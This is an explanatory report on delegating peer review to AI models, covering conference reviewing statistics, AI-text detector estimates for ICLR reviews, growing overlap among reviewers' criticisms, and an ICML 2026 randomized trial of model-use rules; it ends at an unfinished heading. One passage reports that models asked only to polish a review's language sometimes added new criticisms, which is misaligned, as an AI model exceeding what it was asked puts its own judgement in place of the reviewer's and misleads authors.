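# Risks of delegating scientific evaluation to AI as AI does more of the research

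## What scientific evaluation does and why it is being handed to AI

Scientific evaluation is the work of deciding which research to believe, publish and build on. Its best-known form is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Reviewers now often do part of this work with large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, code and reason. A few conferences commission whole reviews from models, and models also write a growing share of the papers. If the same kind of system both produces research and judges it, it may miss a mistake as a reviewer for the same reason it missed it as an author. AI companies face a version of this problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. An undetected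 mistake in that research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, a field that publishes mainly through yearly conferences. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that these conferences review full papers and often carry at least as much prestige as journals. Their organizers have also long run experiments on their own reviewing, so data are available.

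### How reviewers judge a paper

In 2021 NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) received 9,122 papers, most of them at the end of May, and sent out decisions at the end of September. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by that year's program chairs, describes the steps. Each paper went anonymously to an area chair, a senior researcher who recommended reviewers and oversaw their work. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, who each wrote a report, scored the paper from 1 to 10 and rated their own confidence. The authors had a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and the area chair wrote a summary and recommended a decision. A senior area chair compared recommendations across many papers before the program chairs made the final decisions.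 They accepted about a quarter of the papers. The roughly 9,000 committee members were unpaid.

Reviewers check papers less thoroughly than outsiders may suppose. The NeurIPS form allowed reviewers to call themselves "fairly confident", three on a scale of five, without having checked the mathematics carefully. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) expected its 2026 reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, where theorists often put their proofs. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) notes that most peer review involves no systematic replication of results. Acceptance therefore means that a handful of informed people found the paper convincing when they read it. The tougher tests come later, if at all, when another group repeats the experiment or tries to build on the result.

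### What the judging is for

In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* (2026), the program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) wrote that a review judges a paper on two separate axes, correctness and significance. Correctness means that convincing evidence supports the main claims. The chairs regard this as mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance depends on whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They call significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's taste.

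Reviewers can catch some errors just by reading the paper. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that still contained blanks, "TBD" marks, or notes telling someone to replace placeholder results with real measurements. (Shah does not claim that a model wrote them.) Other errors go unnoticed by almost every reviewer. Kim and colleagues recount an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

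Importance is harder to grade because there is no correct answer to check against. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) used citations as a rough substitute. Seven years after chairing NeurIPS 2014, they compared reviewers' scores for the 414 accepted papers with the papers' citation counts and found no significant correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was weak (0.22), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. They acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers would weaken any correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a high score predicts influence.

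This is also where researchers complain most pointedly about models. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected reactions to ICLR's first round of reviews. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin said that AI reviewers seem unable to tell a paper's limitations from its fatal flaws, and that a model can easily find a hundred limitations in even the best papers ever written. Another researcher suggested asking whether fixing a problem would change the paper's main conclusion.

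Acceptance also directs attention and credit. Nobody can read everything the field produces, so researchers rely on conferences to choose for them. Institutions that hand out jobs, grants and computing resources rely on those choices too, as do members of the public who cannot assess the work. A reviewer who makes no factual mistake can still do damage by passing over an odd but good idea.

Review also gives authors advice, and this function is the easiest to separate from judging. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists improvement as a function of review, alongside verification and gatekeeping. ICLR 2027 offered authors a Google tool that commented on drafts before submission, and did not show the comments to reviewers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that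 after a similar program at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

Finally, reviewing trains the people who do it. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Looking for the weak step in someone else's argument is one way to learn where arguments tend to fail. Kim and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise, and others in which it helped. They consider it an open question which effect it would have in peer review.

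### How far human reviewers agree

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence had two independent committees review the same tenth of NeurIPS submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers and did not tell the committees that a second copy of each paper existed. In both years each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
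|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same share, expected from random decisions | 75% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees disagreed on a quarter of all papers and on half of the accepted ones. These figures describe the same result. Both committees rejected most papers, which counts as agreement, so the disagreements are all among the smaller group that at least one committee accepted. Two committees that each accepted a share p of papers at random would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

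The 2021 disagreement rate flatters the process a little. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them the rate is 26.6%, the figure that Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses. (Huang also clears up a common confusion: 50.6% turns up for 2014 as well, but there it is the share of accepted papers that *survived* the second committee.)

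To explain why committees differ so much, Cortes and Lawrence modeled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's private opinion of the paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

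That is a good argument for having several readers. If the private opinions are independent, averaging three of them cuts their variance to a third, about 0.42, while the shared part stays at 1.28. Each added reader helps less. On these figures, a second lowers the variance by 0.64 and a sixth by only 0.04. Independence is a generous assumption, because reviewers see each other's reports and their opinions converge. Huang warns that this convergence looks like shared insight in the data, which makes reviewing seem more consistent than it is.

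Agreement is not the goal either. Cortes and Lawrence observe that two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly, and both would be wrong. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, scattered ones may be preferable, since consistent errors exclude the same type of paper every time. A paper rejected through a scattered error can still be accepted elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to publication in other venues. A bias shared by every venue's reviewers would remove that second chance. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system that uses models to revise papers, reports that committees of models agreed with each other more than the NeurIPS committees had, especially within one model family. It concludes that the models' signal is reliable, which is hard to accept because the signal may be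 only repeatable.

In 2021, about half the survey responses from area chairs and senior area chairs attributed the split between committees to a borderline paper that could have been accepted or rejected. Other splits were more useful because one committee had found close earlier work, an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of a flaw judged fatal. But a second reader with the same gaps in knowledge as the first will miss the same faulty step, and their two approvals will look like better evidence than one when they are not. Researchers need to measure whether AI models share gaps in this way. As an early sign, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% on average, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers,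 though overlap is not a problem when the criticisms identify real faults.

### Why conferences are turning to models

The pressure to hand evaluation to AI comes from the growing number of submissions. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. NeurIPS went from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year, and that its organizers nearly tripled the committee, to over 28,000 people. The only figure for ICLR 2027 is an unofficial 60,000 from Hiemstra (2026), a researcher writing on Mastodon, who shared a post in which Denny Zhou says this exceeds all the conference's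 earlier years combined.

Recruiting more reviewers helps only up to a point, because expertise takes years to acquire. ICLR's chairs found that about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author who qualified as a reviewer, so those papers increased the reviewing load without supplying any reviewers. For 2027, the chairs limited each author to 20 papers and newcomers to one.

The evidence so far doesn't show that growth in submissions has made decisions more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no increase in randomness between 2014 and 2021, while submissions grew more than fivefold. Huang estimates from public scores that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers and finds no robust trend from 2017 to 2025, although those data stop before the latest jump in submissions.

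AI models are adding to the number of papers. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that much of the growth predates capable AI tools, but by September 2026 they were describing systems that generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot understand or verify the main claims. Established researchers also feel pressure to publish more with these tools. Biswas and colleagues point to autonomous "AI scientists" that write a paper, criticize it and revise it in a loop. Overloaded reviewers have access to the same tools.

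### Four degrees of delegation

The phrase "AI in peer review" covers arrangements that have little in common. In the mildest, a person reads the paper, judges it and writes the review, and a model polishes the prose. The more permissive of ICML 2026's two policies allowed this, and also allowed reviewers to use AI to help them understand the paper.

The same policy forbade reviewers from using a model to suggest content, such as strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors. Other conferences are less strict. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS gives some volunteer reviewers a model to consult as they work, and area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing who had help. 机器之心 reports that ICLR 2027 lets reviewers use models if they disclose it, but anyone who uses one to generate or edit part of a review must also submit their own first assessment and the full record of the exchange.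 The first assessment is the more valuable of the two because it records what the reviewer thought before reading the model's output.

A model can also write the whole review. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one labeled AI review to at least two human ones, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, plans to release an AI review to authors alongside the human reviews, according to its 2027 *Call for Papers*. A reviewer who submits a model's text as their own also delegates the whole review, but without disclosing it.

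AAAI's instructions left the last step, deciding which papers advanced, to humans, and its AI reviews carried no scores. In practice, reviews can still shape the decision. ICML 2026 had about 14 submissions for every area chair, and a busy chair will rely on the reviews and so adopt whatever judgement went into them. It is hard to tell from a finished review where that judgement came from. Kim and colleagues cite tests in which detection software often classified reviews as AI-written when people had written them and used a model only for polishing.

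## ICLR, 2024 to 2027: how many reviews models write and how alike they have become

ICLR posts its reviews online, including those of papers it rejects, so researchers can follow the spread of AI reviewing there from year to year. Reviewers write their reviews in the autumn before the conference. The reviews for ICLR 2027 became public on November 7, 2026.

### How many reviews

In 2024 Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text they examined from four AI conferences, including ICLR (cited in Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*).

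The best-known figure dates from November 2025. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had grown suspicious of long-winded reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses and offered a reward for a scan of ICLR's submissions. Pangram Labs, which develops detection software, then screened all the reviews.

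Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, ran Pangram's detector and their own on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 44% as human, while theirs classed 5% as AI-generated and 34% as human. Both classed fewer than half of the reviews as human, so the results differ mostly in how much of the work they attribute to the models.

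The newest figures come from *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026). Gusev ran two publicly available AI-text detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews from 2020 onward, including 125,850 for the 2027 edition.

| ICLR edition | Reviews that MELD flags | Reviews that GigaCheck flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

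ICLR let reviewers use models, but for 2026 it required them to disclose this and held them responsible for any falsehoods the models produced. A reviewer who had a model write a review from scratch also risked breaching the confidentiality of an unpublished paper. After the complaints of November 2025, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to flag reviews for a closer look. Area chairs would then have to identify the bad ones, helped by evidence from authors, such as invented references. Penalties could include rejection of the reviewer's own papers. This approach protects reviewers from false accusations, but a model-written review with no obvious falsehood will probably go unpunished.

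The 2027 rules rely more on reviewers' own records. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, senior organizers can compare a reviewer's unaided first assessment with the posted review. They treat a substantial mismatch, or any use of a model to write the first assessment, as misrepresentation. The policy also suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original text without using a model. Since ICLR allows disclosed use of models, the rising flag rate does not measure rule-breaking.

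### What a flag means

A detector gives each text a score, and its user must choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Reviews from before ChatGPT serve as the reference because people almost certainly wrote them. Huang shows that ICLR 2023 is the last edition that qualifies, since 99.9% of the reviews collected for it predate ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Gusev scored 110,080 reviews from before 2023 with each detector and set its threshold so that only one in a thousand exceeded it. In a similar check by Emi on ICLR's 2022 reviews, Pangram's detector labeled about one in a thousand as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated.

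These checks limit the mistaken flagging of purely human text. They cannot show how a detector will treat a human review that a model has polished, because no such reviews existed before ChatGPT. To test this, Saha and colleagues started from 3,499 human reviews written for conferences in 2017 or earlier and had models produce versions with different amounts of human input. On the harder part of their test, Pangram labeled as AI at least 97% of the wholly model-written reviews, 3.1% of the polished ones and none of the untouched human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, labeled 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI.

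An error rate of 3% is far too high for punishing reviewers, because at a conference with 75,000 reviews it could produce 2,250 false accusations. It matters less for estimating how many reviews models wrote. Even if every reviewer at ICLR 2026 had written a draft and polished it with a model, Pangram, with an error rate of 3.1%, would have flagged only about 3% of reviews, far below the 21% it found.

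A bigger uncertainty is how to count reviews that a model expands from a person's notes. In the same experiment, models turned lists of points averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679 words. Pangram labeled 92.6% of these reviews as AI, although the main judgements had come from people. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21% probably includes reviews of mixed authorship. It is safer to read it as the share of reviews whose prose a model wrote, though an unknown amount of the opinion in them came from people. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) give a similar caution about their own estimates for ICLR and the journal Nature Communications, saying that a choice between "AI-generated" and "human-written" oversimplifies how people work.

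Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to polish a review's language, especially if the reviewer had attached the paper or set a high word limit. Pangram labeled about 20% of the reviews from such loosely worded requests as AI.

MELD is much more sensitive to polishing than GigaCheck. In Gusev's tests, it flagged all of 5,000 model-written reviews, but also 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished without changing their points. So MELD's 62.7% for ICLR 2027 cannot be the share of reviews that models wrote. GigaCheck flagged only 7.7% of the polished reviews, but it missed about a third of the model-written ones. A steady share of wholly model-written reviews and a growing share of edited ones would explain why the two detectors' results diverge after 2025. A change in the models that reviewers use would also explain it, if GigaCheck detects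 some of them less well.

Some evidence comes from author complaints and surveys rather than detectors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 papers and found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. Authors often cited concrete evidence, and in one case the reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. However, Pangram had published its labels online and some authors may have seen them before complaining, so the accusations and the labels are not fully independent. In a survey at ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of responding reviewers under a complete ban admitted using a model.

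This evidence is more reliable for estimates about a whole conference than for judgments about individual reviews. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detection algorithms in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* and found single reviews hard to classify. Gusev likewise says nobody should use the labels to act against an individual reviewer.

### Measuring shared criticisms

The prevalence of model-written reviews does not by itself show that they harm reviewing. Conferences assign each paper to several reviewers partly because they notice different things, and Gusev set out to measure whether reviewers still do.

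In the first step, the model GPT-6 Luna reads one review and lists each distinct problem the reviewer raises, with a supporting quotation. In the second, Luna reads the lists from all the reviews of one paper, but not the reviews themselves, and groups entries that describe the same problem. Two entries belong together only if one fix or one reply from the authors would address both. For example, "No comparison with method X" would match "Why is X not among the baselines?", but complaints about two different missing baselines would not match each other.

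The overlap between reviews A and B is then

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|),

which is the number of problems that both raise, divided by the length of the shorter list. Suppose that review A lists eight problems, B five and C six. A and B both object that the experiments use only one dataset, B and C both question the same assumption, and nothing else matches. The overlaps are 1/5 for A and B, 1/5 for B and C, and 0 for A and C, which average 13%. Review C adds five problems that the other two had missed.

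Gusev averages the overlap within each paper and then across papers.

| ICLR edition | Average overlap | Problems shared by a pair | Distinct problems in three reviews | New problems from a third review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10.8% | 0.49 | 19.79 | 6.17 |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 0.42 | 19.44 | 6.11 |
| 2025 | 9.1% | 0.45 | 20.34 | 6.38 |
| 2026 | 12.0% | 0.61 | 19.92 | 6.12 |
| 2027 | 21.3% | 1.10 | 18.98 | 5.46 |

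The safest comparison is between the last two rows, which both use reviews captured during the discussion between authors and reviewers. The earlier rows use final versions. (No final versions exist for 2026, because the organizers reset that year's reviews after a security incident.)

The overlap between reviewers' lists of problems rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Shorter lists can raise this ratio, but they don't explain the increase, because reviewers listed slightly more problems in 2027 and the number of shared problems also rose when Gusev compared only pairs with lists of the same lengths. Authors lost less feedback than the near-doubling suggests. Three reviews of a paper raised 19 distinct problems, about 5% fewer than the year before, and the third review added 5.46 new problems instead of 6.12, a fall of 11%.

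The measure also does not show whether the shared criticisms are right. If two reviewers both notice a broken proof, overlap rises and the review process has worked. The worrying cases are those in which both make the same mistaken objection or both miss the broken proof, and Gusev's data cannot be used to count either kind.

Models did almost all of the measuring. Gusev checked the first step against criticisms that people had marked in two existing collections, 218 reviews of Nature-family papers and 60 NeurIPS reviews. Luna's quotations matched 96.7% of the criticisms in one and 94.2% in the other. Gusev could not check the grouping, which determines the overlap, against human judgments because no public data record which criticisms from different reviews people consider the same.

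Gusev compared Luna's groupings with those of three other models. The majority of the three agreed with 83.6% of the matches Luna made, and Luna found 78.4% of the majority's matches. When each of the four models did both steps by itself on a smaller sample, all four found that overlap at ICLR rose by 7.0 to 9.6 points from 2026 to 2027, though they differed more on its level. The rise is therefore unlikely to be specific to Luna, but, as Gusev acknowledges, the comparison would do little to reveal a mistake that all four models share.

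Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all of the paper's code and text, while Gusev supplied the idea, outlined the experiments and supervised. Gusev has released the reviews, the extracted criticisms and the groupings, so other researchers could have people check a sample of the matches.

### How far models explain the rise

If models are making reviews more alike, two flagged reviews should overlap more than two unflagged ones. In the raw 2027 figures, the overlap was 27.5% for flagged pairs and 14.5% for unflagged pairs. But some papers may attract both more flagged reviews and more obvious complaints, so Gusev compared pairs within the same paper, using papers with at least two reviews of each kind. Flagged pairs overlapped more than unflagged pairs by 3.0 percentage points in 2024 and 2025, and by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027.

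Luna might match two reviews more easily when both are written in the style of a model. To test this, Gusev took 600 papers from before ChatGPT and had Luna rewrite two human reviews of each while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain some of the gap but not most of it.

The detector could also be picking out reviewers who always made stock criticisms, with or without a model. Gusev checked for this in the ICLR 2020 to 2023 reviews by treating the 45% with the highest MELD scores as if MELD had flagged them. Pairs of these reviews overlapped less than other pairs in 2020, by 3.3 points, and by 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.2 points. A machine-like style alone therefore did not go with repeated criticisms. Flagging reviews with GigaCheck instead still gave gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points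 for the two recent periods, so the result does not depend on MELD.

Even with both tests, the evidence is observational, because reviewers choose whether to use a model. Those who do may have less time or know the subject less well, and they might have raised the most obvious problems anyway.

Overlap also rose between reviews that MELD did not flag, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027, which is the bigger problem for a simple causal explanation. Overlap across all pairs rose by 9.3 points, 5.6 more than among unflagged pairs, and Gusev assigns the difference to flagged reviews. He calls this an accounting, not an estimate of what models caused.

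In his figures, nearly all of the increase in average overlap came from reviews becoming more similar within each type of pair. The rise was largest in pairs where MELD flagged both reviews, from 14.1% to 27.5%. These pairs also grew from 21.3% to 40.4% of all pairs, but if each type had kept its 2026 overlap, the change in mix alone would have brought the average to only about 12.6%. Wider use of models therefore explains little of the increase unless the models, or the ways people use them, also changed.

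The change in the unflagged reviews is harder to explain. MELD misses many polished reviews, but polishing barely changes overlap. Reviewers could be taking criticisms from a model and putting them in their own words, which no text detector would flag. Gusev offers this only as speculation, but it fits the data. If it is right, flag rates understate how much judgement reviewers have handed over to models.

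A change to the review form could account for part of the general rise in overlap. ICLR's 2027 form asked for "critical strengths" and "critical weaknesses", where the previous form had asked for strengths and weaknesses, and that wording could steer everyone toward the same main problems. Gusev did not test the 2027 wording, but a field on clarity and novelty in the 2023 form raised that year's overlap by about a point. The new form cannot easily explain why flagged pairs of reviews overlap more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Overlap also rose at other conferences in their latest editions, though by less, from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML and from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS.

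### What reviewers now criticize

Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent models to review 800 conference papers with long appendices, using a one-line prompt like one a hurried reviewer might type. On the ICLR 2027 papers, an average of 62.0% of the weaknesses the models listed drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews for ICLR 2021 to 2024. The tendency seems to be new, since the share for the older GPT-5 stayed below 30%.

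Posted ICLR reviews also draw on appendices more than they used to. In samples of 200 papers a year, 6.06% of the weaknesses listed in reviews drew on the appendix for the 2025 edition, 11.27% for 2026 and 27.60% for 2027. The 2027 reviews were written after the release of the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. If people still drew 6% of their weaknesses from appendices and models drew 62%, about 38% of the 2027 weaknesses would have come from models. This estimate is rough, because reviewers may have used other models or changed their own habits, but it does not require an AI-text detector.

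The 62% overstates how peripheral the models' criticisms are. Ghosh and colleagues counted a weakness if any of the evidence for it came from the appendix, so the figure includes contradictions a model found between an appendix and the main text. Only 14.19% of the models' weaknesses relied on the appendix alone, compared with 4.36% of people's. The researchers did not check which criticisms were correct, and they acknowledge that an error in an appendix is still an error and that many of the models' points are valid. They also used a model to trace each weakness to its section, though they checked a sample by hand.

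Their stronger complaint is that the models' reviews almost never challenged the opening pages, where authors explain what problem they are tackling and why it matters. The reviews instead called for more experiments, repeated runs and significance tests. Gusev's data show a similar shift across ICLR as a whole. Between the 2020–2022 editions and 2027, requests for more statistical rigor rose from 2% to 7% of all criticisms, and those about the scope of experiments rose from 13% to 18%. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%.

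Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, 2026) studied ICLR and NeurIPS reviews up to 2025 and found that LLM-assisted ones devoted more of their length to summary and less to originality. The reduced focus on originality matters because a longer list of missing statistical tests does not replace a judgement of whether an idea is new. The study also found more attention to clarity, but it counted praise as well as criticism.

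Emi points out that most authors probably ask a model for a review before they submit, so a model-written peer review repeats advice they have already had. ICLR helped authors get these early reviews for its 2027 conference through the Google tool that Andreas and colleagues describe. At ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the tool's comments prompted them to run new experiments.

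### Journals

The pattern also appears outside machine learning, though less clearly. Gusev found that overlap in first-round reviews from 2026 was 5.8 points above the 2019 to 2023 average at F1000, a group of open publishing platforms, and 2.5 points above it at the PLOS journals. Across five journal sources, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 5.4 points more than two unflagged ones. The gap was clear at F1000, PLOS and the Copernicus geoscience journals, but it could have been zero at BMC Medicine and the physics publisher SciPost.

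Few journal papers have four reviews, so Gusev also used papers with three. The pooled estimate uses 2,228 papers that had both flagged and unflagged reviews. Open journals can also let later reviewers read earlier reports, which would make the reports more alike even if no reviewer used a model. At PLOS, the drop in new problems from each review was too small to distinguish from no change. Gusev also cites a 2026 paper in Organization Science by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, which found that LLM-generated reviews at one management journal covered a narrower range of topics. That result concerns the breadth of single reviews, so it does not show that two reviewers repeated each other.

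### Higher scores

Reviews written with models also tend to be more favourable. Russo and colleagues, in *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), classed at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews as LLM-assisted. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, those reviews tended to give higher scores, and the papers that received them were more likely to be accepted. Emi found that reviews with more AI text also gave higher scores at ICLR 2026. He argues that reviewers who used a model only to express their own opinions would give the same scores as everyone else, so many must have let the model judge the paper too.

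That does not follow from the scores alone, because reviewers who turn to a model may already be more lenient or less sure of themselves. Wu and colleagues found that the language of reviews had changed most among reviewers who reported low confidence. In 2026, ICML assigned its rules on model use at random, and Kim and colleagues found that allowing limited use had almost no effect on scores, although many reviewers broke the rules they were given.

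## ICML 2026: a randomized trial of rules on using models in review

ICML 2026 offers cleaner evidence than ICLR on how models affect reviewing, because its organizers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules on model use. Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026, with an anonymous survey of the reviewers.

### The two rules

The conservative policy banned models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. For example, a reviewer could upload the paper to a model that does not train on its users' data and ask about a mathematical concept, but could not ask for a summary. ICML suggested that reviewers write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses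 and their overall judgement outside the model's interface, then use the model only to polish the text.

ICML banned all use of models in review in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that the organizers then surveyed past reviewers and found them split. Of the 74 who answered the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule, so any single rule would have alienated many people. When the conference asked all authors and reviewers a few months later, a smaller share insisted on a ban. Authors required a ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and half would accept either.

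Other venues have similar rules. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* (2026), the computer vision conference CVPR banned reviewers from using models to write reviews in 2025. The journal *Accounting Review* lets reviewers improve their language with AI if they disclose it, but tells them not to upload any part of a manuscript.

### Whom the organizers could randomize

The organizers respected everyone's stated preferences, which limited the trial to people who were flexible. It had two parts.

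In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either rule, moved a random tenth of them (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive rule. Papers under the ban went only to reviewers who were also under the ban, while the other papers could have reviewers under either rule.

In the second, they randomized reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

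The second comparison better isolates a rule's effect on reviewers, but it leaves out everyone with a firm preference, including the third of reviewers who specifically wanted to use models. The first comparison includes such people, but unevenly, because a paper moved to the ban could no longer get a reviewer who had chosen the permissive rule. Its reviews might therefore differ because of who wrote them as well as which rule they followed.

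### Nearly identical decisions

The results for the randomized papers were as follows.

| | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

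The rule had almost no effect on whether a paper was accepted. The margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates is about two percentage points with samples of this size, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance. Within papers, scores differed by only 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004.

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule in the first comparison and 5.5% longer in the second. In the first, area chairs also rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points after adjusting for how generous each area chair was. Adjusting for length as well halves that difference. Length is a poor guide to quality, and Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful.

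Kim and colleagues did not find higher ratings when they compared the randomized reviewers, where the difference was −0.007. However, only 560 papers had ratings for both groups, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.08. The reviewers who asked for the permissive rule may write reviews that area chairs like better, with or without a model.

Reviewers who used models thought they had gained much more than this. In the survey, 76.2% of them said a model had improved their reviews, and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations, though the confidence ratings in the trial show no such effect. A similar share, 76.3%, said they had saved time, which may well be true, but the trial did not measure it.

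### How far reviewers kept to the rules

Kim and colleagues ran their survey in July 2026 and received 1,486 valid responses. Of these, 1,311 came from reviewers, about 7% of the conference's total. Among the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using a model anyway.

Of the 425 respondents who reported working under the permissive rule, 155 (36.5%) described at least one forbidden use. Of all 425, 24.2% had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% used it to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another use, checking technical correctness, was reported by 40.7%. The policy did not mention this use, though it is hard to distinguish from judging the paper. Respondents who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was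 allowed. One had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

These rates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the survey excluded reviewers ICML had caught and people may not confess even anonymously. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, at 41.0% of responding reviewers compared with 25% of all reviewers, but correcting for that barely changed the results.

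Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector. It classed as human-written 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban and 37.0% of the reviews of papers under the permissive rule. The first figure includes papers whose authors had insisted on the ban. Among the randomized reviewers, the shares were 48.2% and 35.4%.

Even under the ban, Pangram detected signs of a model in about half of the reviews, more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using one. False positives probably explain little of the gap, since Pangram flagged none of the fully human-written reviews in the test by Saha and colleagues, although some of those reviews may have been in its training data.

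### What the trial can rule out

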